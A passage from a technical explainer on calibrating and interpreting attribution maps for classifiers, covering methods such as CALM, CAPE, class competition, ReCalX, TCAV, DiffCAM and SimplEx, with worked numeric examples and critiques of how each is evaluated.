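An order is a more modest result than a set of magnitudes, and the order-only tests are suited to checking it. But the software still rescales the final map to between 0 and 1 for display, so one pixel may look twice as strong as another when it only comes earlier in the order. Showing each successive tenth of the pixels in a distinct colour would avoid suggesting a ratio, but it still couldn't show properly that two features are interchangeable. In the cat classifier, the best insertion schedule reveals either the ears first and the whiskers last or the reverse, and the choice is arbitrary.

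## Tying attribution values to class scores

A classifier outputs "cat" when the cat class has the highest score, but most attribution maps explain only the cat score, not how it compares with the scores of other classes. Several groups have tried to improve on this with map calibration, which gives attributions a stated unit, such as a share of a class probability, so that readers can compare them between features and between classes.

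### Why one class score is not enough

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and each class score is simply the sum of what three features add to it:

| Feature | Adds to cat | Adds to dog | Cat probability without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Whiskers | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Collar | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

With all three features present, the cat score is 6, the other class's score is 3, and the cat probability is 0.95. The features don't interact in either score, so gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give the map (2, 2, 2) for cat, which is correct for the cat score. But removing the collar leaves the probability at 0.95, because both scores fall by 2 and the difference between them stays at 3. Removing the ears reduces the difference to 2, and removing the whiskers reduces it to 1.

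Subtracting the dog map from the cat map gives (1, 2, 0), the amount each feature adds to cat's lead over dog. With two classes, these values can be read as ratios. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds of cat against dog, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and the whiskers add twice as many points as the ears.

With more classes, cat has a separate lead over each rival. Suppose the network also has a lynx class, and the ears add 2 to the lynx score, the whiskers add 2 and the collar subtracts 1 because few lynxes wear one. The scores are now 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 3 for lynx, and the cat probability is 0.91. Without the ears it is 0.84, and without the whiskers it is 0.71. Without the collar, lynx ties with cat and the cat probability drops to 0.49. The collar had no effect before and now has the largest, although the cat and dog maps have not changed.

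A method could explain the class probability directly, which depends on the scores of all the classes. In the two-class network with an empty baseline, cat and dog both start at a probability of 0.5, and the Shapley values for the cat probability are 0.15 for the ears, 0.30 for the whiskers and 0 for the collar. But softmax creates interactions that the scores didn't have. Removing the ears lowers the probability by 7 percentage points and removing the whiskers lowers it by 22, but removing both lowers it by 45. The probability also levels off near 1. If the rest of the picture added 5 points to the cat score, removing the whiskers would lower the probability by only 0.2 percentage points, and a map with a fixed colour scale would be almost blank.

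Competition between classes also affects maps of real photographs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that looks for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a network to recognise a chosen class. For one photograph, a network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The researchers ran the search once for each class, with the same settings, and the two maps highlighted visibly different regions. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) gives an example with a picture of a cat and a dog. The method shows the network random parts of the picture and records the dog probability. The cat's region gets a low value on the dog map because the dog probability falls whenever the cat is visible.

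### CALM: the probability that the cue was here

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Grad-CAM extends, suits networks that compute a coarse grid of scores for each class and average each grid to get the class score. CAM displays one class's grid after setting negative values to 0 and dividing by the largest value.

Suppose the grid has only two positions, and a picture has a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The cat grid is (4, 0) and the dog grid is (0, 2). The class scores are therefore 2 and 1, and the cat probability is 0.73. After rescaling, the cat map is (1, 0) and the dog map is (0, 1). The two animals look equally strong in the maps, although the cat's position added twice as much to the cat score as the dog's position added to the dog score.

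In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out a more basic fault, which is that adding the same constant to every class score changes the CAM map but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If we add 4 to every position in both grids, the cat grid becomes (8, 4) and the right side of the cat map goes from 0 to half strength. They also tried to write out what a CAM value means, and concluded that even experts would struggle to understand the description. In *Beyond Softmax* (2025), Oh and Noh discuss the same fault and propose adding a separate output layer that scores each class on its own, without softmax.

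Kim, Choe and colleagues instead changed the network so that its values have a meaning from the start. Their method, class activation latent mapping (CALM), assumes that the network recognises a class from a cue at one position z in the grid. The attribution of that position is the joint probability that the cue is there and that the class is c:

R_z = p(c, z | x) = p(c | x, z) × p(z | x)

The two factors of R_z come from two branches at the end of the network. One outputs a weight for each position, p(z | x), with the weights adding up to 1, and the other outputs the class probabilities at each position, p(c | x, z). The network's probability for a class is the sum of R_z over all positions, so completeness holds without a baseline.

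For the picture of the cat and the dog, suppose the weights are 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, and the cat probabilities are 0.9 on the left and 0.5 on the right. Multiplying them gives a cat map of (0.54, 0.20), which sums to a cat probability of 0.74. The dog map is (0.06, 0.20), which sums to 0.26. All four values are in the same unit, so a reader can compare them between positions and between classes. Subtracting the dog map from the cat map gives (0.48, 0), so cat's entire lead over dog comes from the left side.

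The training data don't label where the cue is. One version of CALM trains the network only to make the sum over positions high for the correct class. The other uses expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. At each step, the network estimates where the cue was, given the correct class. In our example, it would assign a probability of 0.54 / 0.74 = 73% to the left. Training then uses this estimate as a target and adjusts the network to raise the joint probability of the correct class, mostly on the left. The "cue location" is therefore a quantity inside the model that isn't checked against human labels.

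Kim, Choe and colleagues tested the maps on pairs of bird species that differ in only a few listed attributes, such as those of the head and the wing. They subtracted one species' map from the other's and checked whether the difference fell on those parts. CALM did better than CAM and the other methods in this test, and also in a test that removed highlighted pixels and classified the picture again. With some additional steps, it also improved on earlier results in locating objects. In a supplement, they judge CALM's maps the easiest for people to understand, based only on their own opinion of example pictures. The bird test is a sensible way to check differences between classes, but it assumes that the network tells the species apart by their anatomy. If the network used the background instead, even a correct map would fail the test.

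CALM's main drawback is lower classification accuracy, as Kim, Choe and colleagues report. Its last step is a plain sum over positions, so the earlier layers have to do more of the computation. A developer also has to train a CALM network, so the method can't explain a different network already in use. The grid is also coarse, and each position receives information from a large area of the picture, so the values divide the probability exactly among grid positions but not among the pixels beneath them.

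A region's share of the probability also differs from the effect of removing that region. Suppose that covering one side of the picture sets its weight to 0 and changes nothing else. Covering the left side lowers the cat probability from 0.74 to 0.5, a fall of 0.24, although the left side's value is 0.54. Covering the right side raises the probability from 0.74 to 0.9, although the right side's value for cat is 0.20. The right side lowered the average because the cat probability there was only 0.5. A reader who took every coloured region as evidence for the cat would get the direction of the right side's effect wrong. The difference between the two class maps is safer in this example because it gives the right side a value of 0.

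### CAPE: comparing regions between classes

CALM needs a new branch to supply the weights. In *CAPE* (2024), short for "CAM as a probabilistic ensemble", Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues calculate similar weights from the class scores that a network already produces, mainly to make maps of different classes comparable. They note that dividing all the maps by one shared maximum would also do this, but the values would still show only relative importance, not how much each region contributed to the result.

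An obvious approach is to apply softmax at each position and average the probabilities. But this doesn't give the network's own answer, because the network averages the scores first and then applies softmax. In the two-position picture, the cat probability is 0.98 on the left and 0.12 on the right. These average 0.55, while the network's probability is 0.73. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that nobody can work out the exact share of the original probability that each region supplied. They therefore replace the final step with one that does split up, in which region i contributes

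P(i, c) = [exp(S_ic) / Σ_k exp(S_ik)] × [exp(m_i) / Σ_j exp(m_j)]

Here S_ic is the score of class c at region i, including the constant the network adds for that class, and m_i is the average of the region's scores over all classes. The first factor is the probability of the class at that region. The second is the region's weight, on the reasoning that a region with high scores probably contains part of an object.

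In our picture, the average scores are 2 on the left and 1 on the right, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The cat map becomes (0.72, 0.03) and the dog map (0.01, 0.24). Summing each map gives a probability of 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog. The cat's side of the cat map is now three times as strong as the dog's side of the dog map, whereas CAM showed them as equal. Adding a constant to every score no longer changes the maps.

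The new step adds only one adjustable number to the network, a temperature that divides the scores before softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Training the new layer directly on the correct labels was difficult, so it learns mainly by matching the probabilities from the ordinary output layer. Developers can train both layers together from scratch, in which case the rest of the network learns only from the ordinary layer. They can also add the new layer to a trained network and train it alone.

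The paper's main example is a photograph of a Siberian husky, which looks much like an Alaskan malamute. CAM highlights similar regions for both breeds. CAPE gives husky a lead of 1.9 percentage points and shows where the lead comes from. The most husky-like region favours husky by 2.3 points, and the most malamute-like region favours malamute by 1.9. The five regions that most favour husky add 5.9 points to its lead, and the five that most favour malamute subtract 4.8. Together, these ten regions account for 1.1 points of husky's 1.9-point lead, or 58%. These values come close to what the ratio reading requires, since they have a unit and can be added.

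However, the map explains the CAPE layer's probabilities, which can differ greatly from the ordinary layer's. For the same photograph, the ordinary layer gives husky 36.9% and malamute 14.7%, a lead of 22 points, while the CAPE layer gives 12.8% and 10.9%. The map divides up the 12.8% and doesn't explain the 36.9%. Such gaps can arise because, on ImageNet, Chowdhury and colleagues trained the CAPE layer to imitate the ordinary one only when the two chose different classes. Matching all the probabilities was too hard. If a developer keeps the ordinary layer for predictions and uses CAPE for maps, her maps explain a much less confident model than the one in use. If she uses the CAPE layer for both, the maps match the predictions, but the predictions differ from the original ones.

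CAPE did worse than its competitors on some of the usual tests for such maps, which multiply the picture by the map and classify the result. A CAPE map dims the features that huskies and malamutes share, such as the shape of a dog's body, and the network is much less certain without them. To do better on the tests, Chowdhury and colleagues also offer μ-CAPE, which displays S_ic + m_i, with negative values set to 0. This restores the shared regions and improves the results, but the values no longer add up to the class probability. CAPE's values have a clearer meaning, and its worse results reflect a limitation of the tests more than of the map, because tests that reward highlighting the whole dog can't measure what separates two breeds.

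The display also loses much of what the method gains, because the software rescales each map separately before colouring it. Readers can see the percentages only if the software prints them on the map, as in the husky example.

CAPE values differ from removal effects for the same reason CALM values do. Suppose covering the right side of the two-position picture sets that side's weight to 0. The cat probability would then rise from 0.75 to 0.98, even though the cat map gives that side a small positive value.

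### Making class maps compete

Both methods change the network, but Walter, Vreeken and Fischer change only the maps in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025, revised February 2026). They argue that maps highlight irrelevant areas along with relevant ones because each map usually explains a single class score. They instead compute maps for several classes with an existing method and have the classes compete for each pixel. They report that this improves 18 attribution methods on 7 kinds of network, by a factor of up to two.

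The paper's first version, *Now you see me!* (March 2025), sets out the procedure:

1. Choose K classes and compute an attribution map for each.
2. At each pixel, apply softmax to the attributions of the K classes, which gives each class a share M_c.
3. Multiply the pixel's attribution by the share, and set it to 0 unless the share is clearly above the even split of 1/K.

In symbols, where R_c is the pixel's attribution for class c, t is a temperature and τ is the threshold:

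M_c = exp(R_c / t) / Σ_k exp(R_k / t)

new value = R_c × M_c if M_c − 1/K > τ, and 0 otherwise

The first version uses t = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, while the project page uses a threshold of 0.005. It also explains that researchers rarely use the class probability as the target because softmax is nearly flat in the regions that matter, which causes numerical problems.

For the cat map (2, 2, 2) and the dog map (1, 0, 2), the procedure gives the collar a share of exactly one half, so its value becomes 0. This is correct, because removing the collar doesn't change the cat probability. But at a temperature of 0.1, the ears and the whiskers both get a share of almost 1, and the new map is (2, 2, 0). They still look equally important, although the whiskers add twice as much to cat's lead over dog and removing them lowers the cat probability three times as much. At a temperature of 1, the map is (1.46,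 1.76, 0), which puts the features in the correct order but makes the whiskers' value only 1.2 times the ears' value.

The temperature and the threshold therefore affect how bright a pixel is. With two classes and the settings of the first version, a pixel with attributions of 2.000 for cat and 1.997 for dog becomes 0, so it is blank. If the dog attribution is just 0.002 lower, at 1.995, the pixel gets 1.02, about half its original strength, and is clearly visible.

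The map also depends on which classes compete. Walter and colleagues suggest choosing classes that suit the task, such as the subtypes of a disease, or using the few most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the single most and least probable. In the network with the added lynx class, a competition between cat and lynx leaves only the collar on the cat map. If all three classes compete, each feature's attribution for cat ties with its attribution for exactly one other class, so the feature gets a share of one half. The new map, (1, 1, 1), is as even as the original, although removing the ears, whiskers or collar lowers the cat probability by 7, 20 or 42 percentage points, respectively.

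In the first version, the main test used 12,500 grids of four random photographs each. A map for the class of one photograph should highlight only that quarter of the grid, and the researchers measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside it. A map that ignored the content would get about 0.25. These are the results for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network:

| Method | Share in the correct quarter | With class competition |
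|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The gain for guided backpropagation is very large, and it addresses the weakness that Yang and Kim found with their pasted dogs. But the grid test suits class competition especially well, because the four competing classes were the four classes in the grid. Class competition assigns each pixel mostly to the class with the highest attribution there, which is what the test checks. On ordinary photographs with several objects, guided backpropagation's share rose only from 0.15 to 0.22.

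The change had little effect on insertion test results. For guided backpropagation on ResNet50, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.65 when based on class probability and from 0.68 to 0.70 when based on accuracy. Some other combinations got worse. With a newer network, ConvNeXt, the accuracy-based score for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, fell from 0.81 to 0.53. Walter and colleagues suggest that insertion tests favour maps that cover whole objects, while their maps emphasise distinctive parts. For example, when a coffee mug could be a beer glass, the mug map concentrates on the handle. This could plausibly explain small losses, but probably not the fall from 0.81 to 0.53.

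None of these results shows that the new magnitudes are right. The share of attribution in the correct quarter can rise from 0.35 to 0.89 if the procedure erases 93% of the attribution outside that quarter without changing anything inside it. The test would give the same result whether the handle of the mug was twice or ten times as bright as the rim. Insertion tests check only the ranking of features. Class competition is therefore best understood as a better way to select features for a class, and a separate test is needed to check whether the remaining brightness reflects their relative importance.

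Some of the erased attribution may also have been correct. When a network sees all four photographs at once, one photograph can affect the score for another's class, so attribution outside the correct quarter isn't necessarily a mistake. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) prevented this influence in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* by giving the parts of the grid separate output layers, so that the rest of the grid couldn't affect a score.

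A map can also highlight the expected region when that region has no influence. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) describes networks for a two-class task that relied mainly on the features of one class and identified the other by the absence of those features. Maps for the second class still put a high share of attribution in the expected region, but removing pixels did not confirm that the region mattered. The paper advises against judging maps by appearance or by a single measure.

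Walter and colleagues do provide some direct evidence of influence in their example pictures. For one photograph, a network gave "zebra" a probability of 1.00. Removing the pixels that plain guided backpropagation highlighted for "bison" lowered that probability to 0.00, so the bison map had covered the zebra's features. With class competition, removing the bison pixels left the zebra probability at 0.97, and removing the zebra pixels lowered it to 0.01. A photograph of a cougar gave a similar result, with "lynx" as the rival. These tests cover only a few selected pictures, but they check whether the maps of two classes point to features with different effects, which is what a developer needs to know.

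### Calibrating the probabilities behind a map

A map that divides a predicted probability among features is only as meaningful as that probability. Probability calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a network assigns 95% probability to predictions that are right only 80% of the time, the map's values add up to a number that is too high. Probability calibration differs from map calibration, but it affects every attribution method that compares a model's outputs on altered inputs, including occlusion, LIME and Shapley values.

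Such methods need sensible probabilities for pictures with missing patches and for table rows with replaced values. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that networks are often badly calibrated on these inputs, and work out how this affects importance. They define the predictive power of a set of features as the reduction in the model's average loss when those features are visible and all others are removed, compared with removing everything. The loss is the usual one for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They prove that

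predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias measures how far the model's output with all features removed is from the actual class frequencies. The information is what we can learn about the correct answer from the model's output with those features visible. The calibration error measures the mismatch between predicted and actual probabilities on the altered inputs. If the model is perfectly calibrated on all of them, only the information remains.

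Calibration error can reverse a ranking of features. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and two equally common classes, and it assigns each class a probability of 50% when both features are missing. With only A visible, the model is right 80% of the time but always assigns its predicted class a probability of 99%. With only B visible, it is right 70% of the time and assigns its predicted class a probability of 70%.

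| Visible feature | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.24 |
| B | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

A carries more than twice as much information about the answer as B, yet it gets a negative value, because the loss is very high when the model gives 99% probability to a wrong answer. In a chart of these values, A would seem to make the model worse and B would seem to be the only useful feature.

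The remedy, ReCalX, adjusts the model's confidence according to how much of the input is missing. The standard technique, temperature scaling, divides all class scores by one number T, chosen on intact inputs. ReCalX uses a separate T for each level of removal:

1. Divide the fraction of removed features into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For each bin, remove features from validation examples at random until the fraction fits the bin.
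3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest loss on these altered examples.
4. When computing attributions, divide the class scores of each altered input by the temperature of its bin.

Dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model's chosen class stays the same for every input. Decker and colleagues used 200 validation examples, with 10 altered copies of each example per bin, and found little benefit from more than 10 bins. Computing explanations typically takes only milliseconds longer.

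In the example, keeping only A or only B removes half of the features, so both cases fall in the same bin. If they are equally common, the best shared temperature is about 3. The predictive power of A then becomes 0.19 and that of B 0.05. ReCalX has corrected the order, but A now looks four times as important as B, while the true ratio is about 2.3. One temperature per bin can correct the model's average overconfidence in that bin, but not a difference in overconfidence between two features.

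Calibration on altered inputs did improve a lot in the experiments. The table gives the largest calibration error over the levels of removal for ImageNet networks, with zeros in place of the removed features:

| Network | Original | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
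| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made the vision transformer worse, so calibrating a network on intact images doesn't guarantee sensible outputs on damaged ones. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by between 7% and 92%, depending on the dataset and the network.

To test whether better calibration leads to better rankings, Decker and colleagues averaged Shapley values over 1,000 examples, removed the top features from the data and retrained the models. On an electricity dataset, removing the three features that ReCalX ranked highest raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original model's top three. On other datasets, removing ReCalX's top features also raised the loss more whenever the two rankings differed. This is good evidence that ReCalX finds features with more information about the answer. But remove-and-retrain tests the information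 in the data more than the original model's use of it, and it tests only the order of the features. The result also concerns importance across a tabular dataset, while an attribution map explains one input.

ReCalX can give a nonzero value to a column that has no effect on the model. Suppose a row of data has eight columns, removed values are replaced with the column's average, and one column already holds its average. Removing that column leaves the row unchanged, but the fraction removed goes from 0 to one eighth, which is in a different bin. If this raises the temperature from 1 to 1.5, the model's probability for its answer falls from 95% to 88%. The column then appears to have an effect of 7 percentage points, and so would a column that the model ignores.

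Decker and colleagues also prove a bound for single explanations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 × ln(1/δ))

The bound gets smaller as calibration improves, but at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) its square-root term alone is about 4.9. A Shapley value of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two such values differ by at most 2, and their mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. At 95% confidence, the bound is therefore uninformative even for a model with no calibration error. The square-root term falls below 4 only when the confidence is under about 86%. Reducing it to 0.1, which would still allow typical errors of about 0.3 per feature, would lower the confidence to about 0.1%.

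The better evidence for single pictures comes from an experiment in which Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to 200 photographs and measured how much the attributions changed. ReCalX reduced the average change by 3% to 23% for all four networks and all three methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and the removal of single features), whether the methods replaced removed parts with zeros or blurred them. Steadier attributions make it easier to trust that a small difference between two features is repeatable, though not necessarily that it is correct.

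## Adding examples to show how much a feature matters

Suppose the ears are brighter on the attribution map for one photograph of a cat than on the map for another. Kim and colleagues ask whether this would tell us how important ears are when the network predicts "cat". It would tell us very little, because the software may have rescaled each map separately, and two photographs are too few to show whether ears usually affect the prediction.

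More pictures can help with both problems. If we know how strongly a network responds to typical pictures of ears, we can judge whether its response to a new picture is strong or weak. If we measure the effect of ears in hundreds of cat pictures, we can see how consistent the effect is.

### Counting how often a concept helps

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method that Kim and colleagues proposed, measures the effect of a concept, meaning anything a user can illustrate with pictures, such as stripes. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a developer follows these steps:

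1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations (the outputs of the units) in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction of v.
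5. Count the share of zebra pictures in which the score rises.

In symbols, where h is the zebra score as a function of the activations a(x) for picture x:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction v. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

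TCAV found that stripes mattered to "zebra" and red to "fire engine". With only 30 pictures per concept, it also found that arms mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, perhaps because photographs of dumbbells often show people holding them. In a network that graded diabetic eye damage from 0 to 4, a type of aneurysm more common at level 2 scored fairly high for level 1. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and a doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight at level 1. A map of one eye couldn't have shown this problem, because it lay in how the network treated level 1 across all eyes.

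The TCAV score measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. Suppose we have 100 zebra pictures. In all of them, moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score at a rate of 5 and moving towards "grass" raises it at a rate of 0.01, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1. Moving towards "savannah" raises the zebra score at a rate of 10 in 60 pictures and lowers it at a rate of 0.1 in the other 40. Its TCAV score is only 0.6, although its average effect of 5.96 is the largest of the three. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score uses only the sign of the effect and say that other measures could include its size.

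Like the plain gradient, TCAV also handles redundant features poorly. When either ears or whiskers are enough for the cat classifier, a concept vector that isolated the ears would get a TCAV score of 0 on pictures with intact whiskers. A concept that lowered the cat score in every picture would also score 0. Still, the TCAV score can be informative when importance varies a lot between networks, as in Yang and Kim's benchmark, where TCAV had the best contrast score.

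### Scaling concepts to class scores

For each picture and concept, *Visual-TCAV* adds a map of where the network responds to the concept and a number for how much the concept contributed to a class score.

The method weights each detector in the layer by its average activation on the user's examples of the concept minus its average activation on random pictures. It then adds up the detectors' grids with these weights and discards negative results. To scale the map, it measures how strongly the concept typically appears in the random pictures and in the user's examples, and sets these levels to 0 and 1. If the levels are 2 and 10, a response of 6 becomes 0.5, and anything above 10 becomes 1.

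Setting the scale from examples is a good way to avoid a problem with rescaling each map separately, which makes something look bright in every map. In one test, researchers trained a network on pictures with letter tags and looked at maps for the letter "C" in pictures without one. The average strength of these maps was 0.003 with the scale from examples and 0.44 when the software rescaled each map by its own minimum and maximum.

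The map shows only where the network recognises a concept. To measure influence on a class, the method applies integrated gradients to the detector grids, with all-zero grids as the baseline. It keeps the positive attributions and scales them so that their total for each class is

(gain in this class's score over the baseline) / (largest gain of any class)

It then multiplies the attributions by the detectors' weights for the concept and by the concept map, and adds up the results. Suppose a picture raises the "dalmatian" score by 10 points, the largest increase for any score, and the "ox" score by 6. The attributions then total 1 for dalmatian and 0.6 for ox. If "spotted" gets 0.55 for dalmatian, that is 5.5 points. In a real example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

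Unlike a pixel map, these numbers can separate concepts that occupy the same place. A golf ball's dimples and its round shape cover the same pixels but can have different attributions. But the values don't add up across concepts. If one detector responds to both cars and wheels, both concepts can receive full credit for it, so 0.4 for "car" and 0.4 for "wheel" don't mean that the two together contribute 0.8. The method also discards negative attributions and rescales the positive ones to match the net total. If the positive ones total 14 points and the negative ones −4, the positive ones shrink to a total of 10, and a concept that supplied 7 points appears to have supplied 5.

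To check Visual-TCAV's attributions, the researchers trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training pictures tagged with a letter for the correct class ranged from 0% to 100% across the networks. They then tested each network on 600 pictures with wrong tags. If accuracy fell, the tag mattered more than the object. Visual-TCAV's attributions for cucumbers and for the taxi tag followed these results closely. Ordinary TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags in every network trained with tags, as expected from a measure of consistency.

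The network trained with a tag on every picture had learned to classify any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no attribution. But it couldn't attribute the prediction to the absence of the other two tags, because it locates where a concept is present.

A second check covered 49 concept-class pairs. The researchers removed each concept's direction from the activations and measured the class score. For one network, restoring the concepts ranked first, second and third by attribution raised their measure by 4.23, 0.49 and 0.02. The order of the attributions matched the order of the effects perfectly in three of the four networks, and the rank correlation in the fourth was 0.75. This is encouraging, but putting two or three concepts in the right order isn't very hard, and the check doesn't compare the ratios between attributions with the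 ratios between effects.

The paper also tests whether GPT-5, a language model, can tell from Visual-TCAV and from ordinary maps whether the object or the tag mattered more. GPT-5 answered correctly 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with integrated gradients. This setup gives Visual-TCAV an advantage, because its display names both concepts and prints a number for each, while with the other two GPT-5 had to compare areas of colour. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison with people, who had done little better than guessing with ordinary maps in the study by Kim and colleagues.

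### Comparing a picture with reference examples

Examples can also replace an artificial baseline, as the tumour-free slides did in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*. Li, Zhao and colleagues proposed a map of this type in *DiffCAM* (2025). It highlights what separates a picture from a group of reference pictures.

The DiffCAM paper gives the example of a model that predicts whether students pass a language test from their reading and writing scores. The model adds the reading score to three times the writing score, and a student needs 230 to pass. A student with 40 in reading and 60 in writing gets 220 and fails. A gradient method would highlight writing because the model is more sensitive to it. But if students who pass average 70 in reading and 60 in writing, this student differs from them only in reading, so DiffCAM highlights reading.

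Both answers are correct. The student would pass with either four more points in writing or ten more in reading. The gradient shows which score changes the result fastest, and DiffCAM shows how this student differs from those who passed.

For pictures, DiffCAM averages each detector's grid to get one number per detector, and calculates the weights

w = V⁻¹ × (z − μ)

Here z holds the picture's numbers, μ holds their averages over the reference pictures, and V describes how the numbers vary among them. The map is the sum of the detectors' grids, each multiplied by its detector's weight. If the detectors vary independently, the formula divides each number's difference from its average by a measure of that detector's variance. If two detectors are both 2 units above their averages and the second has four times the variance of the first, the first gets four times the weight, because a difference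 of 2 is more unusual for it.

The class score doesn't appear in this formula. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because the method also works on networks that learned from pictures without class labels. But it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know how much a feature influenced a prediction. Suppose a detector responds to watermarks, but the network's last layer gives that detector a weight of 0 for every class. If the picture has a watermark and the reference pictures don't, DiffCAM can highlight the watermark strongly, even though removing the detector's response wouldn't change any class score.

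The maps did reasonably well in standard tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, removing the pixels they highlighted lowered the class probability about as much as removing those highlighted by other leading methods. On chest X-rays, the maps scored 0.492 out of 1 for matching the areas marked for pneumonia, compared with 0.467 for Grad-CAM. Like the grid test for class competition, the X-ray test checks which areas a map highlights, but not the relative strengths of two areas.

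DiffCAM is more useful for finding out why a picture is unusual. Li and colleagues compared handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, with a reference group of ordinary zeros. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray dots and curves. A developer could then erase a dot and run the network again to see whether the dot caused the mistake.

### A prediction as a mixture of examples

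A doctor might find it easier to judge a prediction by comparing the patient with others she knows. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) describes SimplEx, a method that expresses an input as a weighted mixture of examples, then divides the mixture among the examples' features.

SimplEx works on the last layer of activations before the class scores. If h holds the new patient's activations and h_c those of example c, it looks for the weights that give the closest match:

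h ≈ Σ_c w_c h_c, where each w_c is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1

The class scores are a linear function of these activations, so the same weights apply to the scores. Suppose the mixture is 60% patient A, who has a risk score of 3, and 40% patient B, who has a score of −1. The new patient's score is then about 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−1) = 1.4. If no mixture matches h well, the doctor can tell from the remaining distance that the patient is unlike all of the examples.

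To find out which features of A and B account for the match, SimplEx extends integrated gradients. It moves from a baseline patient to each example and records the change in all of the activations, not just in one class score, that comes from feature i. The result is a vector J_ci. It then measures how far this vector goes in the direction of the new patient's total shift from the baseline, h − h′:

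p_ci = [(h − h′) · J_ci] / [(h − h′) · (h − h′)]

The products w_c × p_ci add up to 1 over all the examples and features if the match is exact. For the new patient, they might look like this:

| Example | Weight | Age | Cancer stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Patient B | 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

These values form a scale, on which patient A's stage accounts for 42% of the shift and patient B's stage works slightly against it. But the values divide up a shift in the activations, not in the risk score. Suppose the first feature shifts one activation by 1 and the second feature shifts another by 3, so their values are 1/10 and 9/10. If the risk score depends only on the first activation, the second feature gets 90% of the total without affecting the score.

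Crabbé and colleagues show that passing J_ci through the network's last layer gives the ordinary integrated gradients of example c. Multiplying these by the weights and adding them up gives the change in the score. In the example, the first feature would get the whole change and the second would get nothing. A doctor who wants to know what affected the risk should look at these values instead.

The weights may not be unique either. If patient C lies exactly halfway between A and B, a new patient identical to C can be described equally well as 100% C or as half A and half B. The score is the same both ways, but the doctor sees different patients, and possibly different important features.

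Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer, trained on American patients. Mixtures drawn from a pool of 100 example patients reproduced both the activations and the outputs almost exactly, and about five examples were enough. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers blacked out the pixels with the highest values in every example. When they removed only a few pixels, this worsened the match more than removing pixels chosen by integrated gradients. This is evidence that the values show which pixels matter for the match, but the researchers didn't measure the effect on the class score.

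The choice of examples can change what a doctor concludes. For one British patient whose outcome the network predicted incorrectly, a set of 1,000 American examples made the prediction look trustworthy, because the matching patients were similar and the network had been right about all of them. With 1,000 British examples, the closest match was a patient whose outcome the network had also predicted incorrectly. The examples work like a baseline, since the explanation depends on a comparison the user selects.

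### Prototype networks

SimplEx explains an existing network, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that uses examples to make its predictions. For each class, ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Each prototype is identical to the network's representation of a patch from a training picture, so the software can display that patch.

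For a new picture, the network compares each prototype with every position in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. It turns the distance d at the best position into a similarity,

s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

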